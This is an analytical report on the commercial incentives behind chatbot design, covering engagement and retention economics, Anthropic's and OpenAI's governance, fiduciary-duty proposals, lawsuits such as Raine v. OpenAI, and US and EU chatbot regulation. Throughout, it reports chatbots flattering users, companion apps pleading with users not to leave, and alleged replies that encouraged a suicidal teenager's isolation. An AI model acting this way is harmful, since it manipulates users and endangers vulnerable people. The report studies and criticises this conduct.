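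A small group accounts for much of the total. About 12% of people refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × $500). If everyone valued chatbots as much as the median user does, the March total would be about $16 billion. The average is the right figure for adding up benefits, but very few users value chatbots at close to that amount.

The offers were hypothetical, so nobody had to live without AI for a month. A programmer whose income depends on AI and someone who can't face a month without an artificial partner might also both refuse $500, so their answers would look the same. The researchers did not try to subtract the harm from addiction or lost skills.

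Even a perfect estimate would not show whether chatbots serve people as well as they could. Someone might gain $100 a month from a chatbot that flatters them and $110 from one that doesn't. The survey would record a large benefit from the flattering chatbot, and the user would be right to prefer it to having no chatbot.

Market discipline depends on how easily people can replace one chatbot with another, and the survey results are encouraging. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ clearly in how much they valued AI, which suggests that many people could switch between them with little loss. For example, a person who wants $100 to give up every chatbot may want only $2 to give up ChatGPT alone.

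### Why dissatisfied users stay

Stored memory makes a chatbot harder to replace the longer someone uses it. People can copy their notes into a rival chatbot, but they may not know what the old one had inferred about them. The developer therefore has less need to please long-term users than newer ones.

Habit also discourages switching, because someone who opens the same app every morning rarely compares it with others. Bundling is a third obstacle. A customer who dislikes Copilot may have to give up Word or find Microsoft's cheaper plan to get rid of it. People who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp have no separate subscription to cancel, so Meta loses little even if they strongly dislike the assistant, unless they stop using WhatsApp.

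People can still leave over a serious fault they can see, but these factors give developers some room to let quality decline, and more room to do harm that users find hard to judge.

### Harms that do not damage a reputation

A company loses a customer over a harm only if the customer notices it, blames the product and decides to leave. Suppose a change to a chatbot harms 10% of subscribers. If 30% of them notice, half of those blame the chatbot, and half of those cancel, the company loses 10% × 30% × 50% × 50% = 0.75% of its subscribers. If the change also keeps 1% who would otherwise have left, the company ends up with more subscribers than it would have had without the change.

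Users don't notice many of the best-documented harms. Students who used an unrestricted chatbot didn't realise how much mathematics they had failed to learn, and people often mistook flattery for objectivity. Businesses may overlook such harms too. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company's long list of risks mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of skills not at all. The list is meant to warn investors about anything that might hurt the business, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect the loss of skills to drive customers away.

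A company can also damage its reputation by refusing to do harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute began because Anthropic would not let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Companies improve their reputations by doing what customers and officials approve of, which may or may not be good for users.

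Known failures are consistent with this. ChatGPT's worst documented loss of users followed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but its audience still grew. No published figures show subscribers leaving because of the sycophantic update of April 2025. The clearest protest by paying customers came that August, when they demanded the return of the more flattering GPT-4o and OpenAI restored it.

ChatGPT's growth doesn't show whether these failures drove users away, because it might have grown faster if the failures hadn't happened. Only OpenAI can compare cancellations between people who used the faulty version and people who didn't.

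### Business customers and the people who use what they buy

A bank choosing a coding assistant can give two models the same hundred tasks, count the errors and write a minimum standard into the contract. It will renew if the software works, whether or not its programmers enjoy talking to it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, but adds that some companies are reconsidering what they spend on AI and looking at cheaper models. These companies can run the same kind of test to decide whether to switch.

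Consumers benefit from this pressure when they use the same model as businesses. A model that invents fewer facts for a law firm will also invent fewer for a tenant asking about her lease.

However, the business that buys a chatbot and the person who uses it may want different things. A manager who wants a report by Friday may not mind if the employee producing it forgets how to write one, and that employee can't switch to another supplier. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the model that pushed a voucher on an airline customer who was short of money would have satisfied the airline while harming her.

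Charging businesses by the token also gives developers a reason to produce more text. If a coding assistant uses 30% more tokens to do the same work, the bill rises by 30%. The pricing doesn't protect customers from this, so their protection is to monitor their bills and complain.

Anthropic has less to gain than OpenAI from keeping consumers attached, because it depends much less on them for revenue. Companion apps have the most to gain, since attached consumers are nearly their whole business. But a developer that earns little from consumers also has less reason to look after them. And selling to businesses hasn't eliminated sycophancy, which Conlon and Schwardmann found in both Claude and OpenAI models.

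### Why a flat fee can reward longer conversations

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 2,000 messages that cost the developer half a cent each. The developer keeps $10 a month. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and brings in a profit of $200.

Now suppose the developer makes the chatbot end more of its replies with a question, and the subscriber sends 200 extra messages a month. These cost the developer $1, which cuts its monthly profit to $9. But if the stronger habit lowers monthly cancellations to 4%, the subscriber stays for 25 months on average and brings in $225 of profit. The developer earns more overall, even though it loses money on every extra message. At that cancellation rate, it would break even on the change at 400 extra messages a month.

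The flat fee does protect the heaviest users. Someone who sends more than 4,000 messages a month, or about 130 a day, costs this developer more than the subscription brings in. As long as the company doesn't charge extra for heavy use or show ads, it has a financial reason to limit or discourage a level of use that may also be bad for the user.

A flat fee also makes it profitable to save on computing, for example by sending a difficult medical question to a small, cheap model. The most profitable subscribers pay every month but rarely use the service. The fee also does not protect the many people who use ChatGPT for free.

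### What a public benefit corporation owes its users

The people who run a company may still choose to protect users from some harms that the market doesn't prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things the company must balance: the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

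Users are among the people affected, but a duty to balance interests doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose a new feature would earn $100 million and make 1% of users lonelier. Directors who honestly considered the loneliness could approve or reject the feature, and a court would be unlikely to fault either decision.

Users can't sue to enforce the balance. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, gives that right only to shareholders who own at least 2% of the company. If the company's shares trade on an exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the $2 million threshold now applies there. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, worth about $25 billion at the valuation it has been seeking.

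Delaware also requires the company to state regularly how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's statements describe its efforts but not the results, and proposes a second document on how AI harms everyone other than shareholders.

There is little evidence that a company's legal form changes its products. Flourish, the one companion app that never pressed users to stay when they said goodbye, belongs to a public benefit corporation. But OpenAI completed its conversion to the same legal form in the month that it set its target for more daily users.

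### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides control among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
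| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders' single Class F share lets them choose the directors whom the trust doesn't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have just over half the general votes but a much smaller financial stake, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If most of them can't agree, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A voters. The Class F share lapses if their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

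The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its main power is to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they believed that Claude was making people lonely, they couldn't order a change, but they could replace directors, who could then instruct or replace the chief executive.

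The trust can also block some important decisions under rules that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal report. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would limit its independence. A few weeks earlier, loops had found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained one (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

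The trustees' backgrounds suggest they will pay more attention to large social risks than to everyday use. The four current members have worked mainly in global health, national security, economics and physics. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, a list that doesn't include mental health or consumer protection.

Founder control could still help users indirectly. If the founders decide to give up revenue for users' sake, investors can't vote them out. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the Class F share lapses, so investors will still need time to replace the board. But the same arrangement would protect founders who put growth first, and Anthropic still needs money to pay for the computing power it has already agreed to buy.

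### Who controls OpenAI

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave release decisions to its board.

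It matters that the agreement is with a public official, because an attorney general can press OpenAI about it without owning shares or showing a personal loss. Private challengers have had less success. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether the conversion was right.

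Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are partly supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only the foundation. Ordinarily, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

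OpenAI's history also shows that a board's legal power may have little effect in practice. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, whereas an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't make the dismissal last, because the company was worth little without its staff.

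A board that protects a company's mission can sometimes put it ahead of profit. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent board could defy its owner, Unilever. After one of the board's decisions led to a dispute, several American states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, and a critic complained that Unilever couldn't easily remove the board. Chatbot users might want a board with similar protection from removal.

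Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is publicly known to have stopped or changed a consumer product. They may have had influence in private, since managers can drop a plan they expect a committee to reject, but outsiders can't count such cases.

### Promises about attention and well-being

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn’t to hold your attention", and that it cared less about how long people spent using its product than about whether they did what they came to do. OpenAI also said that it tracks how often people return, so the statement was compatible with the target for daily users that followed in October.

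OpenAI set up a council on well-being the same month. Its members advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, but they have no power to delay a product (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025).

All eight of OpenAI's wellbeing advisors warned the company that its planned erotic conversations in ChatGPT could cause unhealthy dependence and that children would find ways to access them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's software was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. With some 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them.

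OpenAI kept working on the feature after the council's unanimous warning and shelved it when staff and investors also objected. The council may have helped persuade them, but its advice wasn't enough by itself.

Other developers' promises have held better when outsiders could see a breach. Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads, and anyone would notice if it added them. Character.AI announced a date for ending open-ended chat with under-18s, and parents and regulators could check whether it did. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause training if a model became too dangerous, which shows that a company can rewrite even a specific written promise.

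OpenAI could make its promise about attention much easier to check. Whenever it announces a new total of weekly users, it could publish how often people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, and have an outside auditor confirm the method. It could also let the well-being council delay a launch until the company had publicly answered the council's objections. This would be a smaller power than the foundation's safety committee already has.

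## Duties of loyalty, lawsuits and regulation

OpenAI could give its well-being council new powers and remove them a month later, whereas a legal duty is harder to reverse. The law already places strict duties on trustees, lawyers and others who hold power over someone else's affairs, and some scholars argue that chatbot developers should owe the same duties to their users.

### The argument for a duty of loyalty

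A fiduciary is a person or company that must use its power over someone's affairs in that person's interest. The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers become fiduciaries when people use their assistants over long periods. The argument has four parts:

1. **Control.** Developers decide how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes in a crisis. These decisions affect users' mental health, judgment and time.
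2. **Vulnerability.** Users can't inspect a developer's training data or test results. They can change their settings or leave, but neither protects them from a harm they can't see.
3. **Reliance.** Over months of use, people share private information, build routines around the assistant and sometimes become attached to it.
4. **Undertaking.** By designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, the developer implicitly undertakes to act for the user.

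Lange's argument depends on the undertaking because power over someone's welfare isn't enough to make a fiduciary. An employer, for example, has great power over its workers but doesn't have to put their interests first. But courts sometimes find that a company has taken on a fiduciary's role through its conduct, even when its contract disclaims that role.

This is the most disputable part of the argument. A hotel receptionist also seems attentive, but guests don't conclude that the hotel has promised to put their interests before its profits. Lange replies that the strength of an undertaking depends on what the product is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long it is designed to keep them using it. A companion app clearly qualifies, and Lange thinks a general assistant does too once someone has used it for months and given it many personal details. OpenAI has also strengthened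 the argument by telling users that its goals are aligned with theirs, which is closer to an express promise than a friendly tone is.

### Why a conflict of interest is wrong without harm

A trustee who invests a child's inheritance in a business she partly owns breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because the child was entitled to a decision made by someone with nothing to gain from it. Fiduciary law is this strict because the people it protects usually can't tell a good decision from a self-serving one.

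A developer that profits from keeping people engaged and controls how its chatbot is trained is in a similar position. On Lange's view, it has a conflict of interest whenever what increases engagement differs from what is good for users, even if nobody is harmed. A user would only have to prove that the developer let its interest in retention shape the product at users' expense, not that the chatbot made them lonelier, which is very hard to prove.

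Measures tied to retention or revenue create this conflict directly, but a developer that trains on evidence of real benefit is doing what loyalty requires. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence rather than loyalty. It becomes disloyal if the developer learns that the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Meta's heart reactions are hard to classify because they look like a measure of satisfaction, but the team chose them partly because they predict retention.

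Lange takes the remedies from fiduciary law, in a fixed order:

1. **Remove the conflict** if possible. A developer could stop using retention figures to train a chatbot or to choose between versions.
2. **Neutralise it** if it can't be removed. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the chatbot's behaviour, having independent reviewers examine training, recording the reasons for decisions and naming the people responsible.
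3. **Stop the conflicted activity** if neither works.

Neutralising the conflict is harder for a chatbot developer than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one without the other. A chatbot, however, may be trained partly to increase a measure of engagement. The developer would presumably have to stop training it that way, but would not have to close the chatbot.

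A separate team protects users only if it can block a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update even though the team that checked its tone had doubts.

Fiduciaries also have duties of care, candour and good faith. The duty of care includes looking for harm that users can't see. On this view, OpenAI was at fault for not searching conversations in early 2025 for signs of distress, even if a search would have found nothing. The duty of candour requires notice of important changes, which OpenAI didn't give when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

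Lange thinks the duty of good faith can also rule out changes meant to help users. In Lange's example, a developer makes its assistant challenge people more often because it believes this is better for them. The developer expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains it. Lange still thinks the developer wrongs existing users, who never agreed to its idea of what is good for them, unless the law or the protection of children requires the change. Lange also counts flattery as a breach of candour, so a developer that removes it is correcting its own fault. The objection has more force against changes that make an honest chatbot colder or less willing to talk about romance.

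### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lange's proposal is a narrower version of one that the legal scholar Jack Balkin made in 2016, to treat companies that hold people's data, such as social networks, as "information fiduciaries". Lange summarises three objections that Lina Khan and David Pozen raised to Balkin's proposal in 2019.

Critics of imposing a duty of loyalty on technology companies raise three objections. The first is that a company that makes its money by selling its users' attention can't be loyal to them without changing its business, whereas a doctor can put patients first and still run a practice. The company's directors also owe duties to shareholders. The second is that nobody could enforce so open-ended a duty across a service with hundreds of millions of users. The third is that labelling these companies as loyal to their users could do harm, because lawmakers might accept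 the label as a substitute for stronger measures, such as limits on a company's market power.

Lange responds with a narrower proposal, in which the duty would cover only assistants that people come to rely on over time and would work through changes inside companies instead of individual claims for compensation. Lange offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy, and leaves open whether Balkin's broader proposal would work.

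This deals with the third objection reasonably well, although a company could still advertise its loyalty while lobbying against stricter rules. It only partly answers the second, because audit trails and outside reviewers make a duty easier to check, but someone has to require them. The first objection is the hardest to answer. A public benefit corporation may give users' interests some weight against shareholders', but it doesn't have to put users first. For a service that depends on advertising, Lange's order of remedies could lead to Khan and Pozen's conclusion that the business itself has to change.

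Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, is more optimistic that such duties are feasible, because law firms and medical practices already operate under them. Erickson would have a chatbot disclose its conflicts of interest, for example by telling someone who asks about small-business loans that payday lenders fund the platform. But a user who knows about the funding still can't tell how much it affected the answer. Erickson acknowledges that fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to chatbots, so people who believe a chatbot has harmed them have to rely on other laws.

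### What a plaintiff has to show

Most of them use product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries that its products cause. A plaintiff can claim negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. They can also claim strict liability, which applies to a defective product however careful its maker was. In California the main questions are:

- **Design.** Was the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or did the risks of its design outweigh the benefits? A safer design that the company could have used is strong evidence. Plaintiffs can also argue that the company failed to warn them.
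- **Cause.** Was the design a substantial factor in the injury? It need not have been the only one.
- **Foreseeability.** Could the company reasonably have expected this kind of harm?

Causation is often the hardest element to prove. Suppose that 100 in every million users would have a mental health crisis in a given year anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 120. The chatbot caused 20 of the 120 crises, so without other evidence, there is a one-in-six chance that it caused any particular person's crisis. Civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. If all 120 people sued with only statistical evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay for none of the harm.

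Chatbot users who sue can often use their saved conversations as evidence. A transcript can show what a person said before a crisis and how the chatbot replied. But even with transcripts, the loss to someone who has become slightly lonelier over a year is too small and too hard to trace to justify a lawsuit. Product liability therefore gives developers little reason to prevent mild harm to millions of people, though it does give them a reason to prevent rare disasters.

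### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his suicidal thoughts. The parties give different accounts of what followed, and no court has yet decided between them.

| Question | What the parents allege | What OpenAI answers |
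|---|---|---|
| Design | OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, and added human-like features that encouraged attachment | ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and he got round its warnings by saying he was creating a character |
| Cause | ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him draft a note | He had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and found information elsewhere, including from another AI service |
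| Foreseeability | OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages, and the company did nothing | He broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm |

The hundred referrals could help either side. They show that ChatGPT often did what a crisis protocol would require, but they also suggest that it detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversation, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The point about the terms of use seems weak, since such terms are unlikely to deter a person in a suicidal crisis, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used the product.

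The case has moved slowly, and the court was still organising the litigation a year after the Raines sued. In February 2026 a judge combined it with 11 others under a single trial judge and paused them all until that judge took over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the combination and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for it argued that the cases shared the same defendants, product and legal questions, so separate courts would duplicate work and might reach inconsistent rulings. In August the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

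The combined cases are about the designs that keep people talking. In their petition, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed these features to create dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, persistent attempts to continue the conversation and constant availability. To prove this, they will want the company's internal messages and test results. Even if the plaintiffs lose at trial, the cases could make public much of what outsiders have had to piece together from leaks.

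### Character.AI, Google and later suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed the first American lawsuit blaming an AI company for a death. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of the app's characters and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused his death.

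States have since sued Character.AI too. Kentucky alleges that it used addictive design to hook children. Pennsylvania's medical board objects to a character, "Emilie", that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. Google faces a separate claim that its Gemini chatbot drove a man to suicide.

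Some lawsuits are brought on behalf of people who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate and hers are suing OpenAI. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case about his death while a state court deals with the case about hers. Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

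Taking a different approach, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company told the public its products were safe when they weren't. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase their engagement and dependency. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

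A lawsuit over misleading statements can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. A state generally has to show that the company deceived consumers about something that mattered to them, not that the product caused a particular person's breakdown. But a company can comply by promising less. A developer that never called its chatbot safe would face less risk from such a suit, even if the chatbot were just as harmful.

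### The first trials over addictive design

These arguments about chatbots have not yet reached a jury, but similar ones about social media have. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products and failed to warn of the dangers. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who had used both services compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

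Meta had blamed her home life and her difficult relationship with her parents, and YouTube had disputed how much she used it. The Standard reports that the jury rejected both defences. Jurors split 10–2 on negligent design and foreseeability, according to Daily Journal, but a civil verdict in California needs the votes of only nine of the twelve jurors.

The companies asked for a new trial, relying partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The judge refused in June. According to The American Bazaar (2026), she reasoned that the law doesn't cover the companies' own design choices and that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Both companies have appealed, so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

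A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers and awarded the state $375 million. A Kentucky school district that had sought more than $60 million settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube before a trial meant to test the arguments for some 1,200 similar cases (Fortune (2026)).

The largest result came in August, a week into the trial of a lawsuit brought by a group of states. Meta agreed to a settlement that would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the trial produced no finding that it had broken the law. The settlement needed a court's approval.

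Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years, and that the total will rise to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. A separate deal with Texas adds more than $1 billion. Meta argued publicly that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. A company loses less by restricting its product when its competitors must do the same, which may explain why Meta agreed to pay nearly $5 billion more if they settle too.

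These results help people suing chatbot companies in some ways. A jury has accepted that design can be a substantial cause of psychological harm even when a plaintiff had other troubles. Section 230 also protects chatbot developers less, because they can't easily attribute a chatbot's replies to another user. But the social media plaintiffs could separate endless scrolling from the posts in the feed, whereas a chatbot's design affects people mainly through its words. A jury could hardly ignore content in a chatbot case, and companies can more easily argue that the plaintiffs are attacking speech.

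### What the new rules change

Lawsuits compensate people after harm has happened, while legislators are trying to prevent it. In 2026, legislators in 34 American states proposed about 100 chatbot bills, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, JCOTS reports. These laws and similar rules abroad affect different parts of a developer's business.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
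|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis protocols | New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 | What users hear about the chatbot, and how it responds to talk of suicide | Targets for growth and retention |
| Limits for minors | SB 243's break reminders, the proposed federal GUARD Act | Which features children can use, and for how long | Products for adults |
| Bans on manipulative design | The EU's AI Act | The techniques a developer may use to influence people | Manipulation that does no significant harm |
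| Inquiries | The US Federal Trade Commission's orders of September 2025 | What officials know about companies' methods | The products, until somebody acts |

In 2025, New York passed the first American law specifically about chatbots. It requires companies that run AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. California followed with SB 243, which requires a protocol to keep companion chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also not engage in sexually explicit conduct, and must tell the user that it isn't human and suggest a break every three hours.

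Several states have copied SB 243, including its gaps. Industry representatives won exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and many campaign groups withdrew their support. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in such laws may cover mainstream chatbots, and that no technical agency exists to define "reasonable efforts". Attorneys general are usually responsible for these laws but often lack the staff to enforce them.

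In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. The House has passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, which would require crisis referrals and break reminders for minors. Congress had not enacted any law on chatbots by August 2026. A White House order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety laws. This has steered several states towards rules for minors, although JCOTS found that adults suffer the same kinds of harm.

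The EU's ban comes closest to covering the manipulation in companion apps. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 7% would be about $3.5 billion, based on its annualised revenue in November.

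However, the EU's ban applies only where the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that begs a user not to leave is plainly manipulative, but in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment such pleas gained less than a minute of extra conversation. A regulator would probably need evidence of how these tactics affect emotionally attached users over months, and the companies hold that data.

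The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, has the power to demand such data. In September 2025 it ordered Character.AI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' engagement with their companion chatbots, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they limit use by children. The inquiry imposes no rules, but it is the only measure in the table that directly addresses the link between engagement and revenue. Honest answers would also show whether the rules in the table target the right problems.

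### Whether the rules are likely to work

The oldest of these chatbot laws dates from 2025, so there is no good evidence of their effects yet. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice influenced people just as much when it was labelled as coming from an AI, which suggests that reminding users they are talking to a machine won't reduce the harm from sycophancy. Such reminders might still help someone who has begun to believe that a character is alive.

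The three-hour reminder will reach very few people. In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, people averaged only four to six minutes a day with ChatGPT. The reminder could help someone in a delusional spiral, but not the ordinary users who became less lonely when Zhao and colleagues had them give up AI.

Laws that require crisis protocols address the worst outcome through steps that companies can measure. Their effect depends on what a chatbot does after it gives a helpline number. A company could comply with the letter of such a law if its chatbot repeatedly referred a user to help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, even if the rest of the conversation continued unchanged.

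JCOTS wants Virginia to regulate design features for everyone. It proposes default settings with little flattery, no romance and no pretence of human feeling, which users could change. It would also require an easy exit from every conversation, and annual reports on complaints and harmful incidents. These ideas fit the evidence better than reminders do. The defaults would stop developers from choosing the most engaging option for people who never open the settings.

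JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the whole population. It recommends acting anyway, because lawmakers who waited for firm evidence on social media ended up facing dominant companies that had released very little data. It also proposes a review after a year, which would make mistakes easier to correct. The argument is persuasive for measures that are simple to implement and reverse, such as an easy exit, but weaker for a ban that removes a product from millions of people.

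### Objections to regulation

Rules meant to restrain large AI companies might strengthen them, because compliance can cost small companies more per user. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a start-up with 50,000 users pays $10 per user, while OpenAI pays a small fraction of a cent. One Virginia bill proposed penalties of up to $50,000 per violation per day. Paying $50,000 a day could close a start-up within weeks, while OpenAI takes in that amount in under a minute.

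Exempting every small company would be a poor solution, because small companies make some of the most emotionally intense products. JCOTS suggests basing exemptions on what a product can do. A chatbot might be exempt if it kept no memory between conversations or prevented people from using it for more than three hours at a stretch. Meeting that test would be easy for a start-up whose chatbot helps people choose recipes, but not for one that sells a virtual girlfriend.

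Free speech is a serious obstacle to lawsuits and regulation in the United States. The First Amendment may protect what chatbots write, and it protects people's right to receive information. Meta has made a similar objection to the K.G.M. verdict and expects to win on appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. In the Florida State University litigation, a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

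Legislators can regulate an AI companion's memory, time limits and account deletion without regulating content, but this is harder for its reply to a goodbye, because that part of the design consists of words. A rule against deceiving customers would be easier to defend, since American law gives misleading commercial claims little free-speech protection. A companion that says it will suffer if a paying user leaves is arguably making such a claim.

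Age checks threaten the privacy of adults as well as children. A site that has to keep out 15-year-olds must check everyone's age, and the surest method is to collect identity documents, which criminals can steal. Software that guesses ages from behaviour makes mistakes. If it were right about 95% of a billion adults, it would treat 50 million as children, and many of them would have to show a document to get the full service. NetChoice, a trade group backed by Meta and Google, is challenging age-verification rules for social media in court, RTÉ reports.

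Protective defaults for all users reduce the need to know anyone's age, and parents can add limits through linked accounts. But a 15-year-old can switch off a default as easily as an adult can. Legislators have to accept either some loss of privacy or some children getting around the protections. A reasonable compromise would require proof of age only for the riskiest features, such as sexual role-play, and leave homework help open to everyone.

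Regulation can also take away something that helps people. Some Replika users credit the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts, and a ban on AI companions for minors would include isolated teenagers. A company afraid of lawsuits might also make its chatbot end every conversation about despair with a helpline number, even though some people need to talk for longer.

This is a strong objection to banning AI companions outright, but a much weaker one to rules on particular tactics. The evidence on teenagers is too limited to show whether a ban would do more good than harm. A rule requiring the app to say goodbye back takes nothing away from a user who has said goodbye, and an adult who wants a clingy character could still switch one on.
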